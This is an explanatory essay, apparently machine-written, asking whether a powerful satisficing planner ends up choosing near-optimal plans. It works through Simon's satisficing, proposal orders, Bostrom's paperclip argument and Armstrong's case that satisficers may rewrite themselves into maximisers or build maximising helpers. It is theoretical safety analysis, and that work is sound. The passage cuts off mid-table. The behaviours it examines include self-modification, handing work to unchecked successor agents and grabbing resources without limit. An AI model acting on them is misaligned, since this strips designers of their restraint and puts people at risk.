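# Does a more powerful planner produce near-optimal plans when it is asked only for a good one?

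## What does it mean to ask a planner for a good plan?

Satisficing means setting a standard, looking at options one after another and taking the first that meets the standard. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon named the method in the 1950s and contrasted it with maximising, which means choosing the best option available. People satisfice when they rent a flat, and so do many computer programs, such as a scheduler that stops at the first timetable without a clash.

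The same idea applies to any planner, meaning any system that proposes courses of action, estimates how good each one is and selects one. A plan's utility is the score the planner gives it. When the outcome is uncertain, this is the expected score, an average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser selects the plan with the highest utility it can find, while a satisficer accepts the first plan whose utility reaches a threshold. Some researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised decision-makers, doubt that building a satisficer with a modest threshold is enough to get a modest plan from a very capable planner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has argued that the first acceptable plan a powerful planner finds may be close to the best one.

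This matters because any utility function that people write down will probably be flawed, and the flaw does most harm when a planner pushes the function to its maximum. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI whose goal is to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases. Vaccines score well on that goal, but the extinction of all life scores better, since it brings the prevalence to zero. The paper connects the problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people wanted once somebody optimises hard for it. A small ambiguity in the goal can therefore matter more as more computing power goes into devising plans. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that weaker optimisation would make any remaining flaws matter less. A satisficer seems to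 be an easy way to get weaker optimisation, but if its plans drift towards the maximum as it gains power, it loses this advantage when a flaw would do the most harm.

### Why Simon proposed satisficing

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978), who did not have safety in mind, traced the idea of satisficing to a field study of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and their heads kept quarrelling over how to divide spending between maintenance and supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have divided it so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure either return and the two men disagreed about whether a playground was a patch of green in a grey city or a place where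 children played under adult guidance. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"*, finds the concept already present in *Administrative Behavior*, which Simon published in 1947.

Simon formalized the idea in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He objected that standard theory requires people to know what each option could lead to, attach a value to every outcome and rank all the outcomes consistently. He saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. Instead, he proposed a pay-off with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might count anything above $15,000 as satisfactory. He would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to answer each before he sees the next.

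Simon used chess to estimate roughly how much work a planner saves by looking for a good plan instead of the best one. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal variations of the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. Simon looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

Simon (1996) wrote in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that real decision-makers accept good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice." This leaves open what a satisficer would do if its limits loosened. Simon had already touched on this question in his Nobel lecture, where he remarked that the advice decision theory gives would change as computers grew more powerful.

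Philosophers distinguish instrumental from genuine satisficers. An instrumental satisficer stops when looking further isn't worth the effort, while a genuine satisficer would settle for a good option even if a better one took no extra effort to get. *We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper on whether genuine satisficing can be rational, gives the example of Moe, who has five offers for his house, each 20% above the last. All five are open at once, he loses nothing by waiting, and only price matters. An instrumental satisficer would take the fifth offer. A genuine one might take the fourth, but according to the paper there is no good reason to do so, because whatever makes the fourth offer better than the third also makes the fifth better than the fourth. If Moe prefers the fourth buyer because they are friends, he values friendship as well as money and is still optimising.

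That argument is about what is rational, and an engineer can program a stopping rule without asking whether it is rational. Still, it shows why "satisficer" is ambiguous when applied to a machine. The word can describe a program that stops only because further search would take too much computation, and so has nothing to stop it once search becomes easy, or one that stops at a fixed threshold however easy search is. The limits on search may also last a long time. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since Simon, point out that chess has around 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no machine can find the best line by checking them all. They conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising where the options and probabilities are all known, and can do better where nobody can compute or even list them.

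### A definition in three parts

Simon noticed in 1955 that a threshold alone does not determine what a satisficer will do. A chess player who finds one forced mate generally plays it without looking for another, so the choice depends on which mate the player finds first. Simon admitted that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined."

A later discussion made the order part of the definition. Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, was after something looser, an AI that achieves its goal without making huge changes to the world. A commenter called Vaniver replied that a well-specified satisficer in the traditional sense has three parts:

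- a utility function *u*, which gives each plan *x* a score *u(x)*;
- a threshold *u₀*;
- a proposal order *x₁, x₂, x₃, …*, the sequence in which the search considers candidate plans.

The satisficer accepts the first plan *xₜ* in the sequence for which *u(xₜ) ≥ u₀*. Anyone who knows all three parts can work out which plan it will accept.

Suppose four plans, A, B, C and D, have utilities 3, 7, 9 and 10, and the threshold is 6. If the search considers them in alphabetical order, it rejects A and accepts B. The surplus, the amount by which the accepted plan's utility exceeds the threshold, is 1. If the search considers them in reverse order, it accepts D immediately, with a surplus of 4. The utility function and threshold are the same in both runs, so the search order alone determines whether the planner returns a barely acceptable plan or the best one.

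With a fixed threshold, the accepted plan is also the best the search has considered, because every earlier plan fell below the threshold. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later preferred "best so far" to "good enough" as a summary of his idea. In this sense, a satisficer is a maximiser over a short list of plans, and the order in which plans are proposed determines which ones are on the list.

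In extensions that Vaniver mentioned, the threshold can depend on what the search has found so far (Simon thought that people's standards rise when good options come easily), and the next proposal can depend on earlier scores or on chance. If it depends on chance, the fixed order is replaced by a proposal distribution, which gives the probability that the planner proposes each plan. Vaniver also described a "well-behaved" satisficer, which considers plans roughly in order of effort and side effects. Asked to keep a room at the right brightness, it would try adjusting the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. This good behaviour comes entirely from the order in which it considers plans, not from the threshold.

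### A capped goal is not a stopping rule

People often try to get a modest plan by writing a modest goal. Arbital's example is an AI that should paint one car pink. Its utility function is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a thousand pink cars score no higher than one. This goal is meant to make the planner paint one car and stop.

A maximiser doesn't stop at a good plan, because it is never quite certain of success. If a plan scores 1 for producing a pink car and 0 otherwise, its expected score is the probability that it produces the car. The maximiser therefore chooses a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance, whatever other effects the plan has.

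Suppose that each attempt to paint a car pink succeeds with probability 0.99, independently of the others. One attempt gives an expected utility of 0.99, two give 0.9999, three give 0.999999, and *n* attempts give 1 − 0.01ⁿ, which rises with every attempt but never reaches 1. Under the cap, a second pink car adds no utility if the first is already pink, but trying to paint a second car still raises expected utility because the first attempt might fail. Guards and cameras also raise it by making the paint more likely to stay on. The maximiser would prefer to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so raised the probability of success at all.

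The gains from further attempts soon become tiny, but even a tiny gain leads the planner to try again unless the utility function includes a loss that outweighs it. If the function subtracts 0.001 for each attempt, the planner stops after two, because the third adds only 0.000099. But the restraint then comes from the penalty, which has to account for everything the designers would mind losing.

A stopping rule instead lets the planner keep the same capped utility function and accept any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. A single attempt, at 0.99, now passes, and the search can end there. This planner is a satisficer in the three-part sense, with a threshold on the probability of success. Simon's two-valued pay-off was also a capped goal, but his chooser stopped because of a separate instruction to take the first satisfactory alternative. His rule was stricter because it required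 an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If every plan has some chance of failing, no plan would pass.

The 95% rule allows a modest plan but doesn't require one. As Arbital notes, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of a pink car also meets the 95% threshold. If the planner considers that plan first, it will accept it, even though the plan includes extra cars and guards.

### Three ways to be near the best

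Whether a satisficer's plan is "near-optimal" depends on how we measure its distance from the best available plan. We can subtract its utility from the best plan's (the difference), divide its utility by the best plan's (the ratio), or find its place in a list of all available plans from best to worst (the rank).

For a single list of plans, all three measures put the plans in the same order. They come apart over how near is near, and when one compares different tasks. Imagine a purchasing program that scores plans by the dollars they save, with 1,000 possible plans for each of three purchases:

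| Purchase | Best plan saves | Accepted plan saves | Difference | Ratio | Rank (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationery | $2 | $1 | $1 | 0.50 | 300th |
| Freight | $1,000 | $990 | $10 | 0.99 | 600th |
| Software | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | 0.50 | 2nd |

Compared with the best plan for its own task, the stationery plan has the smallest difference in score, the freight plan achieves the largest fraction of the best score, and the software plan has the fewest plans ranked above it. In freight, hundreds of plans score just below the best, so even a below-average plan is almost as good. In software, one plan scores far above the rest, and the second-best plan saves only half as much. A plan that scores so far above the others is worth checking, because its score may come from a loophole.

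The measures also differ in how they depend on the choice of scale, which is arbitrary because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10,000 to every score in the software row raises the ratio from 0.50 to about 0.95 without changing any plan. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the difference 100 times larger. Neither change affects rank, but rank depends on how plans are counted. If each poor plan is listed ten times with trivial variations, every good plan moves into a higher percentile. Quantilisers, which are planners that pick at random from the top fraction of a proposal distribution, use a probability-weighted version of rank. Whether powerful planners end up near the optimum can therefore depend on which measure is used.

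### Four ways to be more powerful

"More powerful" is just as ambiguous. It can mean faster search, better proposals, more accurate estimates or more plans within reach, and each affects a satisficer differently. The earlier example illustrates the differences. It has four plans with utilities of 3, 7, 9 and 10, considered in that order, and a threshold of 6.

A faster search can check more candidates in the same time. This satisficer still rejects A and accepts B, only sooner. If a deadline used to stop the search before it reached B, the extra speed lets it find an acceptable plan where it previously failed. A maximiser gains much more, because it chooses B when it has time to check two candidates and D when it has time for four.

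When a planner makes better proposals, good plans come up earlier. If D moves to the front of the order, the satisficer accepts the best plan at the first attempt, even though the threshold hasn't changed. Bengio and colleagues mention two kinds of chess program that help show how better proposals differ from speed: a neural network that proposes a move instantly from what it has learned, and a program that searches explicitly through a tree of possible moves. Training the network improves its proposals, while a faster processor lets the tree search cover more positions. Speed can also improve proposals, because a planner may run a fast search inside the step that generates each one.

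More accurate estimates matter because a planner can only compare its *estimate* of a plan's utility with the threshold. If it scores A at 7 when A's real utility is 3, it accepts A, whereas a more accurate planner would reject A and consider B. Greater accuracy can also lower the utility of the accepted plan. A planner that underrates B at 5 rejects it and accepts C, whose utility is 9, but a more accurate planner would have stopped at B.

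When more plans come within reach, the list grows. Bengio and colleagues call the range of actions a system can take its affordances, and distinguish these from its knowledge and reasoning. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have almost no affordances. An AI gains many when somebody connects it to the internet. Suppose a new plan, E, becomes available, with a utility of 100. If E comes last in the proposal order, the satisficer still accepts B, which used to have 70% of the best plan's utility and now has 7%. The planner has become more powerful, but its choice is further from optimal. If E comes first, the satisficer accepts E, the best plan on the list, with a surplus of 94.

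## Why might the first acceptable plan be the best one?

When plan E was added to the list, the satisficer chose it only if it was proposed first. Anyone who expects powerful satisficers to produce near-optimal plans therefore has to explain why a near-optimal plan would be proposed early. Writers on AI safety have suggested that the maximising plan might be the first one the planner generates, that picking the best option might take no more effort than picking a good one, and that building a maximiser might be easier for a satisficer than doing the job itself.

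### The maximising plan as the first idea

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI whose task is to make a million paperclips. He first tried a looser goal, any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000. That fails for the same reason as the pink-car goal, since the AI would keep recounting the paperclips. He then tried a stopping rule instead, with a threshold of, say, a 95% probability of success. One would hope such an AI would build a single factory and leave the rest of the galaxy alone.

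But Bostrom wrote that "the first solution that pops into the AI's mind" might be "to implement the probability-maximizing plan". That plan passes the 95% test, so the AI would have no reason to look for another. It would then turn more and more matter into factories and computers to remove its last doubts, an outcome Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion.

As a series of premises, the argument runs:

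1. The planner accepts the first plan that it judges at least 95% likely to succeed.
2. "Carry out whichever plan is most likely to succeed" is itself a plan that the planner can consider.
3. The planner correctly judges that this plan meets the 95% standard.
4. The planner considers it before any other acceptable plan.

Therefore the planner carries out the plan that is most likely to succeed, whatever its side effects.

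The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 1 only describes the design. Premise 3 is plausible for a planner that can find and carry out the best plan, because if any plan reaches 95%, the one most likely to succeed must reach it too. Bostrom supposes premise 4, without arguing for it, to show that there is "no guarantee" that the AI will choose a method people would find sensible.

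A single possible counterexample is enough to defeat the claim that a 95% threshold makes a planner safe, but it doesn't show what powerful planners will usually do. For example, a planner might generate proposals at random, producing the maximising plan once in every 1,000 proposals and other acceptable plans 50 times. The maximising plan would always pass the test, but it would be the first acceptable plan in only 1 case out of 51.

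Bostrom does offer one general consideration, that plans that seem natural to people need not seem natural to a superintelligence. This is a good reason not to trust our guesses about the order in which it would propose plans, but it doesn't favour the maximising plan, since many other strange plans would also reach 95%. Danaher (2014), a philosopher who summarised the argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, admitted that he didn't know what to make of it. He wrote that possibilities that look outlandish now might or might not become probable once an advanced AI exists, and that it is hard to say what standard of possibility such arguments should meet.

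### Where capability comes in

Premise 2 treats "do whatever is best" as a plan, although unlike most plans it doesn't list any actions. It picks out a plan by description, as "the tallest person in the room" picks out a person without naming anyone. Because this description is very short, a search that tried short descriptions before long ones would reach it well before it reached a detailed schedule for building a factory. This is probably the best reason to think that premise 4 might sometimes hold.

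However, the planner still has to find out which plan fits the description. If it accepts "do whatever is best", it must then search for the best plan, as a maximiser would. The description is therefore only as useful as the planner's ability to find the best plan and carry it out.

In a simple model, the success probabilities of the plans that a planner can think up are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the planner has time to examine *k* plans, "do whatever is best" means examining all *k* and carrying out the best one. On average, that plan succeeds with probability *k*/(*k* + 1).

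| Plans the planner can examine | Expected success of "do whatever is best" | Meets a 95% threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | No |
| 9 | 0.90 | No |
| 19 | 0.95 | Yes, just |
| 99 | 0.99 | Yes |
| 999 | 0.999 | Yes |

Suppose two planners both consider "do whatever is best" first, and one can examine 9 plans while the other can examine 999. The weaker planner rejects it and goes on to consider something concrete, but the stronger planner accepts it. So a satisficer can start optimizing as it becomes more capable, even if its threshold and proposal order stay the same.

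But extra capability only makes premise 3 true. Nothing in the model makes a planner consider the maximising plan earlier. If both planners consider the plan to build one factory first, and it has a 96% chance of success, both will accept it and neither will consider "do whatever is best".

Lowering the threshold has mixed effects. With a threshold of 80%, even a planner that can examine only four plans would accept "do whatever is best". But many more of the ordinary plans also pass at 80%, so one of them is more likely to come up first.

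### Taking the best because it is just as easy

Arbital gives a reason that doesn't depend on the planner having an unusual first idea. In many steps of its reasoning, a planner has to pick from a set of ranked solutions, and it can take the highest-ranked one as easily as it can take a random one from near the top. The argument can be put like this:

1. At many steps, the planner has a list of options that it has already scored.
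2. Picking the top option from the list takes no more effort than picking another option above the threshold.
3. The top option is acceptable whenever any option is.
4. When two acceptable choices are equally easy, the planner makes the one with the higher score.

Therefore the planner takes the best option on its list at many steps, although its designers asked only for an acceptable one.

Arbital concludes only that building a satisficer doesn't guarantee that the planner will stay mild. A fourth premise is needed only for the stronger prediction that satisficers *will* drift towards the optimum.

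Premise 2 is right about lists that already exist. A computer makes 999 comparisons to find the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans, and 1,000 to find all the plans above the threshold so that it can pick one at random. Either task takes a tiny fraction of a second.

Scoring the plans usually takes most of the computation. Suppose a planner has 1,000 plans to choose from, one in twenty is acceptable, and scoring each one takes a one-minute simulation. A satisficer that runs the simulations one after another will stop after about 20 minutes on average. Finding the best plan would mean scoring all 1,000, which would take nearly 17 hours.

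The equal-ease argument also makes no difference to which plan this one-at-a-time satisficer chooses. The plan it accepts is already the best it has scored, so it would choose the same one if told to take the top option.

The argument is stronger when a planner scores many plans at once, as a program running on many processors might. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 50 plans in a batch of 1,000 will score at least 0.95. A random choice among these 50 scores 0.975 on average, while the top plan scores 0.999 on average. As computing gets cheaper, the planner can score larger batches in the same time, and the top plan in each batch gets closer to the best possible plan. This is a second way capability could erode restraint, but only if premise 4 is true.

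A threshold gives no support to premise 4, because it treats all acceptable plans alike. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry on the search for a better decision rule than maximising or satisficing, has an example of how permissive this is. Suppose that a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 has found a policy with an expected utility of 0.98. It could also accept a gamble that usually follows this policy but has up to about a 3% chance of following one that is worth nothing, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95. The fact that a satisficer may accept this gamble doesn't allow us to predict that it habitually will, and the same is true of the top option.

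One of the two ways to defend premise 4 is the argument from Moe's house sale, that nobody has a good reason to refuse a better option that has no added downside. But a program follows whatever tie-breaking rule its programmers wrote, and they could easily write one that picks at random from the acceptable plans.

The other defence concerns planners that developers train rather than program by hand. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an attempt to train a lazy AI by penalising it whenever it does more than a problem requires. The page predicts that this training would produce only "a surface patch", which would not last as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. Its main reason is that a planner that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more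 stable structure than one that pushes only a little and avoids building anything that pushes harder.

If this is correct, it matters a great deal, because training would tend to produce maximisers. But the page presents it as a prediction based on a recurring lesson from research on the problem, and doesn't derive it. The claim also concerns whether developers can get a satisficer at all, and leaves open which plan a satisficer would choose.

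### Handing the job to a maximiser

A satisficer can also reach its threshold by having a maximiser do the work. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this would often be the easiest way to do so. In his example, the satisficer values every paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips, so a 90% probability of having made ten is enough.

The argument rests on an inequality. In slightly simplified notation, with *U* for utility and *E* for the expected value:

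*E*[*U* | agent *A* maximises *U*] ≥ *E*[*U* | agent *A* satisfices *U*]

In words, an agent that maximises *U* can expect at least as much *U* as an agent that satisfices it. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. The satisficer sometimes makes a different decision, and loses expected utility when it does. Armstrong's argument then goes as follows:

1. The satisficer has some strategy *S* that meets its threshold.
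2. A maximiser could carry out *S* too, and would depart from it only for something with higher expected utility. Becoming a maximiser therefore also meets the threshold.
3. For a planner that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is simple, while *S* may be complicated.
4. The planner considers simple ways of meeting its threshold before complicated ones.

Therefore the satisficer turns itself into a maximiser.

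Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless programmers find a very good way to ban every variant of this trick. This is a reasonable default assumption even if the argument fails for many particular satisficers.

The inequality holds when the two agents have the same utility function, information and options. Armstrong made an exception for cases in which other agents penalise someone for being a maximiser. One commenter thought that a satisficer might do better by making modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. The inequality would still hold in that case, because a maximiser would also make modest demands if they had the higher expected utility. It would fail only if others recognised the maximiser and opposed it whatever it did.

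The condition about utility functions is more restrictive than it looks. Another commenter imagined a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is 10, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept the gamble, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing. A different satisficer might give no credit for more than nine paperclips in any outcome. It would score the gamble at only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and an agent that maximised the uncapped number of paperclips would be a terrible replacement for it. This satisficer would have to hand over to a maximiser of the capped score, which wouldn't take the gamble but would still add guards and cameras for ever.

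Even when the inequality holds, it shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable. Armstrong's conclusion also depends on premises 3 and 4. A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed this, and thought the conclusion follows only if easier options come first and the planner can easily transform itself.

How easy it is to build a maximiser depends on how capable the planner is. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, compares the AI to a lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and leave all the work to it. According to the page, an AI that merely got its job done and then stopped would probably find it "just as easy" to build such a mind, "once it was smart enough". A weak planner may easily state the plan "build a maximiser and let it do the job", but if it can build only a poor maximiser, the plan's expected utility falls short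 of the threshold and the planner rejects it.

But greater capability also makes the original job easier. A planner that can write a superhuman successor can presumably also get a car painted, which may take much less work. Handing the job to a successor saves effort mainly when the direct plan is long and difficult, as it would be for finding a cure for a disease. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether, as planners improve, doing the job gets easier faster than building something to do it. Armstrong assumes that self-transformation would be simple for a self-improving agent.

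Premise 4 depends on whose effort counts. Suppose a satisficer considers plans from least effort to most, as Vaniver's well-behaved satisficer roughly does. If it counts only its own work, "build a maximiser" may come near the front because it looks like an afternoon of programming. The same plan moves to the very end if the satisficer also counts everything the maximiser will go on to do. Arbital's ideal mild planner would count a successor's optimisation in roughly this way, but getting a planner to do so is a separate design problem.

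Preventing a planner from changing its own code wouldn't prevent this, because it could still build a separate maximiser. A helper could also be extremely dangerous without maximising anything. One commenter's example was a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself. Arbital adds that it is hard to draw a line between agents and other machinery. Even a thermostat forces one part of the world to a set temperature, and a planner could add a great deal of machinery of this sort without building a complete agent. The satisficer's stopping rule doesn't apply to any of these helpers, so they may keep going after the satisficer has what it needs and has stopped.

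The argument that the first acceptable plan might be the best one is still almost entirely theoretical. In a 2026 forum discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Young objected to the related idea that a model would become a maximiser to reduce its uncertainty, because it "isn't empirically grounded, so far".

### A game show that only a maximiser can pass

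In most situations, becoming a maximiser would be one of many acceptable options. But BruceyB, a commenter whom Armstrong thanks in his post, found a case where a maximiser's way of choosing meets the threshold and a satisficer's usual way does not.

Sally is a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, and she is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, her expected utility as a satisficer is therefore:

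½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

This is below her threshold. A maximiser would turn down the 9 paperclips and take the 10, so if Sally became a maximiser before the toss, she would expect:

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Becoming a maximiser meets the threshold, so Sally rewrites herself as one. If her only other option is to stay as she is, it doesn't matter which she considers first, because staying as she is doesn't meet the threshold.

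Sally gets into difficulty because she applies her threshold again after the toss. Before the toss, she needs a win to bring 10 paperclips, because 9 would not make up for the risk of getting only 8. Once she has won, that risk is gone and 9 seems good enough.

She could avoid the difficulty by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. The strategy "if I win, turn down the first offer" has an expected utility of 9, so she can accept it without rewriting anything. Commenters connected this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the strategy it would have chosen before it learned how events turned out. Armstrong thought this supported his argument, because a satisficer that already behaves like a maximiser in many situations has no need to become one.

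But a participant replied that such a satisficer remains closer to the original than a maximiser would be, because it can still use its old tie-breaking rule to choose among strategies above the threshold. Suppose Sally gets 9 paperclips for losing the toss instead of 8. Accepting the first offer then gives an expected utility of 9, and turning it down gives 9.5. A maximiser turns it down, but a satisficer that chooses whole strategies can do either, and may well accept the offer if its rule is to prefer the simplest acceptable strategy.

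In the original game, turning down the offer was the only acceptable strategy because Sally's threshold equalled the highest possible expected utility. Any satisficer with its threshold at the maximum has to act like a maximiser. This makes the example a poor guide to very capable planners with fixed, modest thresholds. If a more capable Sally could win twice as many paperclips at every stage (16, 18 or 20), every strategy would meet her threshold of 9 and she would not need to rewrite herself.

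Armstrong also suggested that a satisficer with limited reasoning power might become a maximiser as a precaution, in case it failed to work out all the right strategies beforehand. For a given task, this reason also weakens as the planner gets stronger, because it can work out more of its strategy in advance.

### Why a satisficer may not stay one

The argument about handing over rests on a more general property of satisficers. A planner is reflectively consistent if it can approve a successor that makes decisions the same way it does. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines a planner as reflectively stable if it will build *only* successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. The definition covers changes to the planner's own code as well as new agents. A paperclip maximiser is reflectively stable in wanting paperclips, because it expects an agent with any other goal to make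 fewer of them.

A satisficer with threshold *θ* approves a successor *B* whenever

*E*[*U* | *B*] ≥ *θ*

Satisficing can be reflectively consistent, since another satisficer can pass this test, but it isn't reflectively stable, since a maximiser can pass too. By Armstrong's inequality, a maximiser will pass whenever a comparable satisficer does. The reverse isn't true. In the game show, Sally approves of becoming a maximiser and disapproves of remaining as she is. A satisficer that decides one step at a time isn't even reflectively consistent in that game.

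Researchers say that a property "tiles" when each agent passes it on to the next, like identical tiles covering a floor. Early work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion was hampered by Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that reason with probabilities and maximise expected utility. These results give some theoretical support to the idea that maximisers can remain maximisers, but they don't cover planners that stop once a plan meets a threshold.

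A satisficer that would approve either another satisficer or a maximiser as its successor has no preference for the maximiser. It can lack stability without tending to change, like a marble on a flat table, which isn't held in place as it would be in a bowl but stays still until something pushes it.

Even a small chance that a satisficer builds a maximiser can add up over a long series of successors, though, if maximisers build only maximisers. Suppose that each time a satisficer builds a successor or rewrites itself, there is a 1% chance that the first acceptable design it considers is a maximiser. The probability that the latest planner is still a satisficer after *n* successions is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% after ten, 37% after a hundred and less than 1% after five hundred.

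This version of the argument needs much weaker assumptions than Bostrom's or Armstrong's. If the planner rewrites itself often enough, the maximiser only has to come first occasionally, and it doesn't have to be the most natural idea or the easiest design. Capability matters because a more capable planner has more opportunities to rewrite itself and to build helpers.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends entirely on it. If the planner always proposes "leave the decision rule alone" before any maximising design, and that option is always acceptable, the chance is zero at every step and the planner never changes. Arbital allows for a similar exception, a planner that builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator and does all its reasoning with fixed, known algorithms that satisfice and never maximise.

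## Which acceptable plan does a search meet first?

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments both depend on which acceptable plan a search finds first, and a threshold doesn't determine that. Armstrong made a similar point in *Defining a limited satisficer*, written four years after he argued that satisficers tend to become maximisers. He called the idea of a satisficer underdefined because it is compatible with many pathological kinds of behaviour. For example, a satisficer might need only one paperclip and have a button that makes one. It can press the button, but it can also turn itself into a maximiser first, or build a second machine with some unrelated goal before pressing it. All of these plans reach the threshold.

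To predict which acceptable plan a search meets first, we need a model of how the planner comes up with plans. The simplest model treats each plan as drawn at random, like a numbered ball from a very large urn.

### Faster search, same plan

Suppose the planner draws plans one at a time, independently, from a fixed proposal distribution and stops at the first plan whose utility *U* reaches the threshold *θ*. If each draw has probability *p* of being acceptable, the search takes 1/*p* draws on average.

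To find out how good the accepted plan is, consider the probability that the search stops at draw *k* with a plan whose utility is at most *x*. The first *k* − 1 draws must fail and the next must land between *θ* and *x*, so the probability is:

(1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ × P(*θ* ≤ *U* ≤ *x*)

Summing over every possible *k* gives P(*θ* ≤ *U* ≤ *x*)/*p*, which is the distribution of utility among acceptable plans. It does not depend on the number of draws or the time each draw takes.

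For example, suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.9. One plan in ten is acceptable, so the search takes ten draws on average. The accepted plan's utility is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.9 and 1, so its mean is 0.95. A planner that scores one plan a minute needs about ten minutes, while one that scores a million plans a second needs about ten microseconds. The mean utility is 0.95 for both, and both have a 10% chance of accepting a plan above 0.99.

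A maximiser with ten minutes to search would benefit much more from the speed. The slow one would examine ten plans, and the best would average 0.91. The fast one would examine 600 million, and its best plan would fall short of 1 by about two billionths.

If a deadline limits the satisficer to five draws, it finds an acceptable plan 41% of the time, and if the deadline allows fifty, it finds one 99.5% of the time. The acceptable plans it finds average 0.95 in both cases.

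The result depends on the threshold staying fixed. Armstrong wanted an AI that would set a reasonable threshold for itself, as people do when they consider how hard a problem is. One obvious way to do this, raising the threshold as the planner gets faster, would lead it to near-optimal plans. Suppose a planner becomes 100 times faster and raises its threshold until the search takes as long as before. Only one plan in 1,000 can now be acceptable, so the threshold rises to 0.999 and the accepted plan averages 0.9995.

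### How far past the threshold?

In the uniform example, the accepted plan's utility is on average halfway between the threshold and the maximum. Other distributions give very different surpluses, because the surplus depends on how quickly plans become rarer as their utility rises.

If utilities follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the mean accepted utility is φ(*θ*)/(1 − Φ(*θ*)), where φ is the height of the curve at the threshold *θ* and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. This mean is 2.37 for a threshold of 2 and 4.23 for a threshold of 4, so its margin above the threshold shrinks from 0.37 to 0.23. Plans become rarer so quickly as utility rises that most accepted plans are only just above the threshold.

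An exponential distribution thins out more slowly. However high the threshold, the plans that reach it exceed it by the same average amount, which is 1 if the distribution has a mean of 1. A Pareto distribution, which economists use to describe large fortunes, has a much heavier tail. With an index of 2 and a minimum utility of 1, the chance that a plan scores above *x* is 1/*x*². The mean utility of accepted plans is twice the threshold, because a few enormous scores pull it up. Half of the accepted plans score less than 1.41 times the threshold.

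| Distribution of utilities | Mean accepted utility, threshold 2 | Mean accepted utility, threshold 4 | Mean of the best of a million plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.37 | 4.23 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3 | 5 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 4 | 8 | 1,772 |

A plan can far exceed the threshold and still be far from optimal. With a threshold of 4, the Pareto satisficer has by far the largest surplus in the table, but its average plan achieves less than 0.5% of the best score among a million plans. The normal satisficer barely exceeds the threshold but gets 87% of the best score.

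The shape of the tail also matters if we set the threshold as a fraction of the best possible score. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a satisficer that stops at 90% of the maximum. This threshold is easy to meet when the scores of a million plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since about 100,000 plans will reach it. With the Pareto distribution, only the best plan reaches it about four times in five. The satisficer then has to act as a maximiser, though its designers might think the threshold is lenient.

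When utility is a probability of success, it can't exceed 1. With a threshold of 95%, every acceptable plan is therefore within 0.05 of the best possible score, which makes it near-optimal if we measure by difference. This is true even of the plan to build one paperclip factory, so the accepted plan's high score can't be what makes Bostrom's example frightening.

### Taking the top of a batch

The commenter also suggested a satisficer that runs for a fixed number of steps and returns the best plan it has found. Programmers call this best-of-*n* selection. Such a planner stops when it runs out of steps, not when it finds a plan that is good enough. If it gets faster and checks more candidates in the same time, its plans get better.

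A planner can combine this rule with a threshold by scoring plans in batches until a batch contains an acceptable one. With uniform utilities and a threshold of 0.9, the size of the batch matters only if the planner then takes the top plan:

| Plans per batch | Mean utility, random acceptable plan | Mean utility, top plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.958 |
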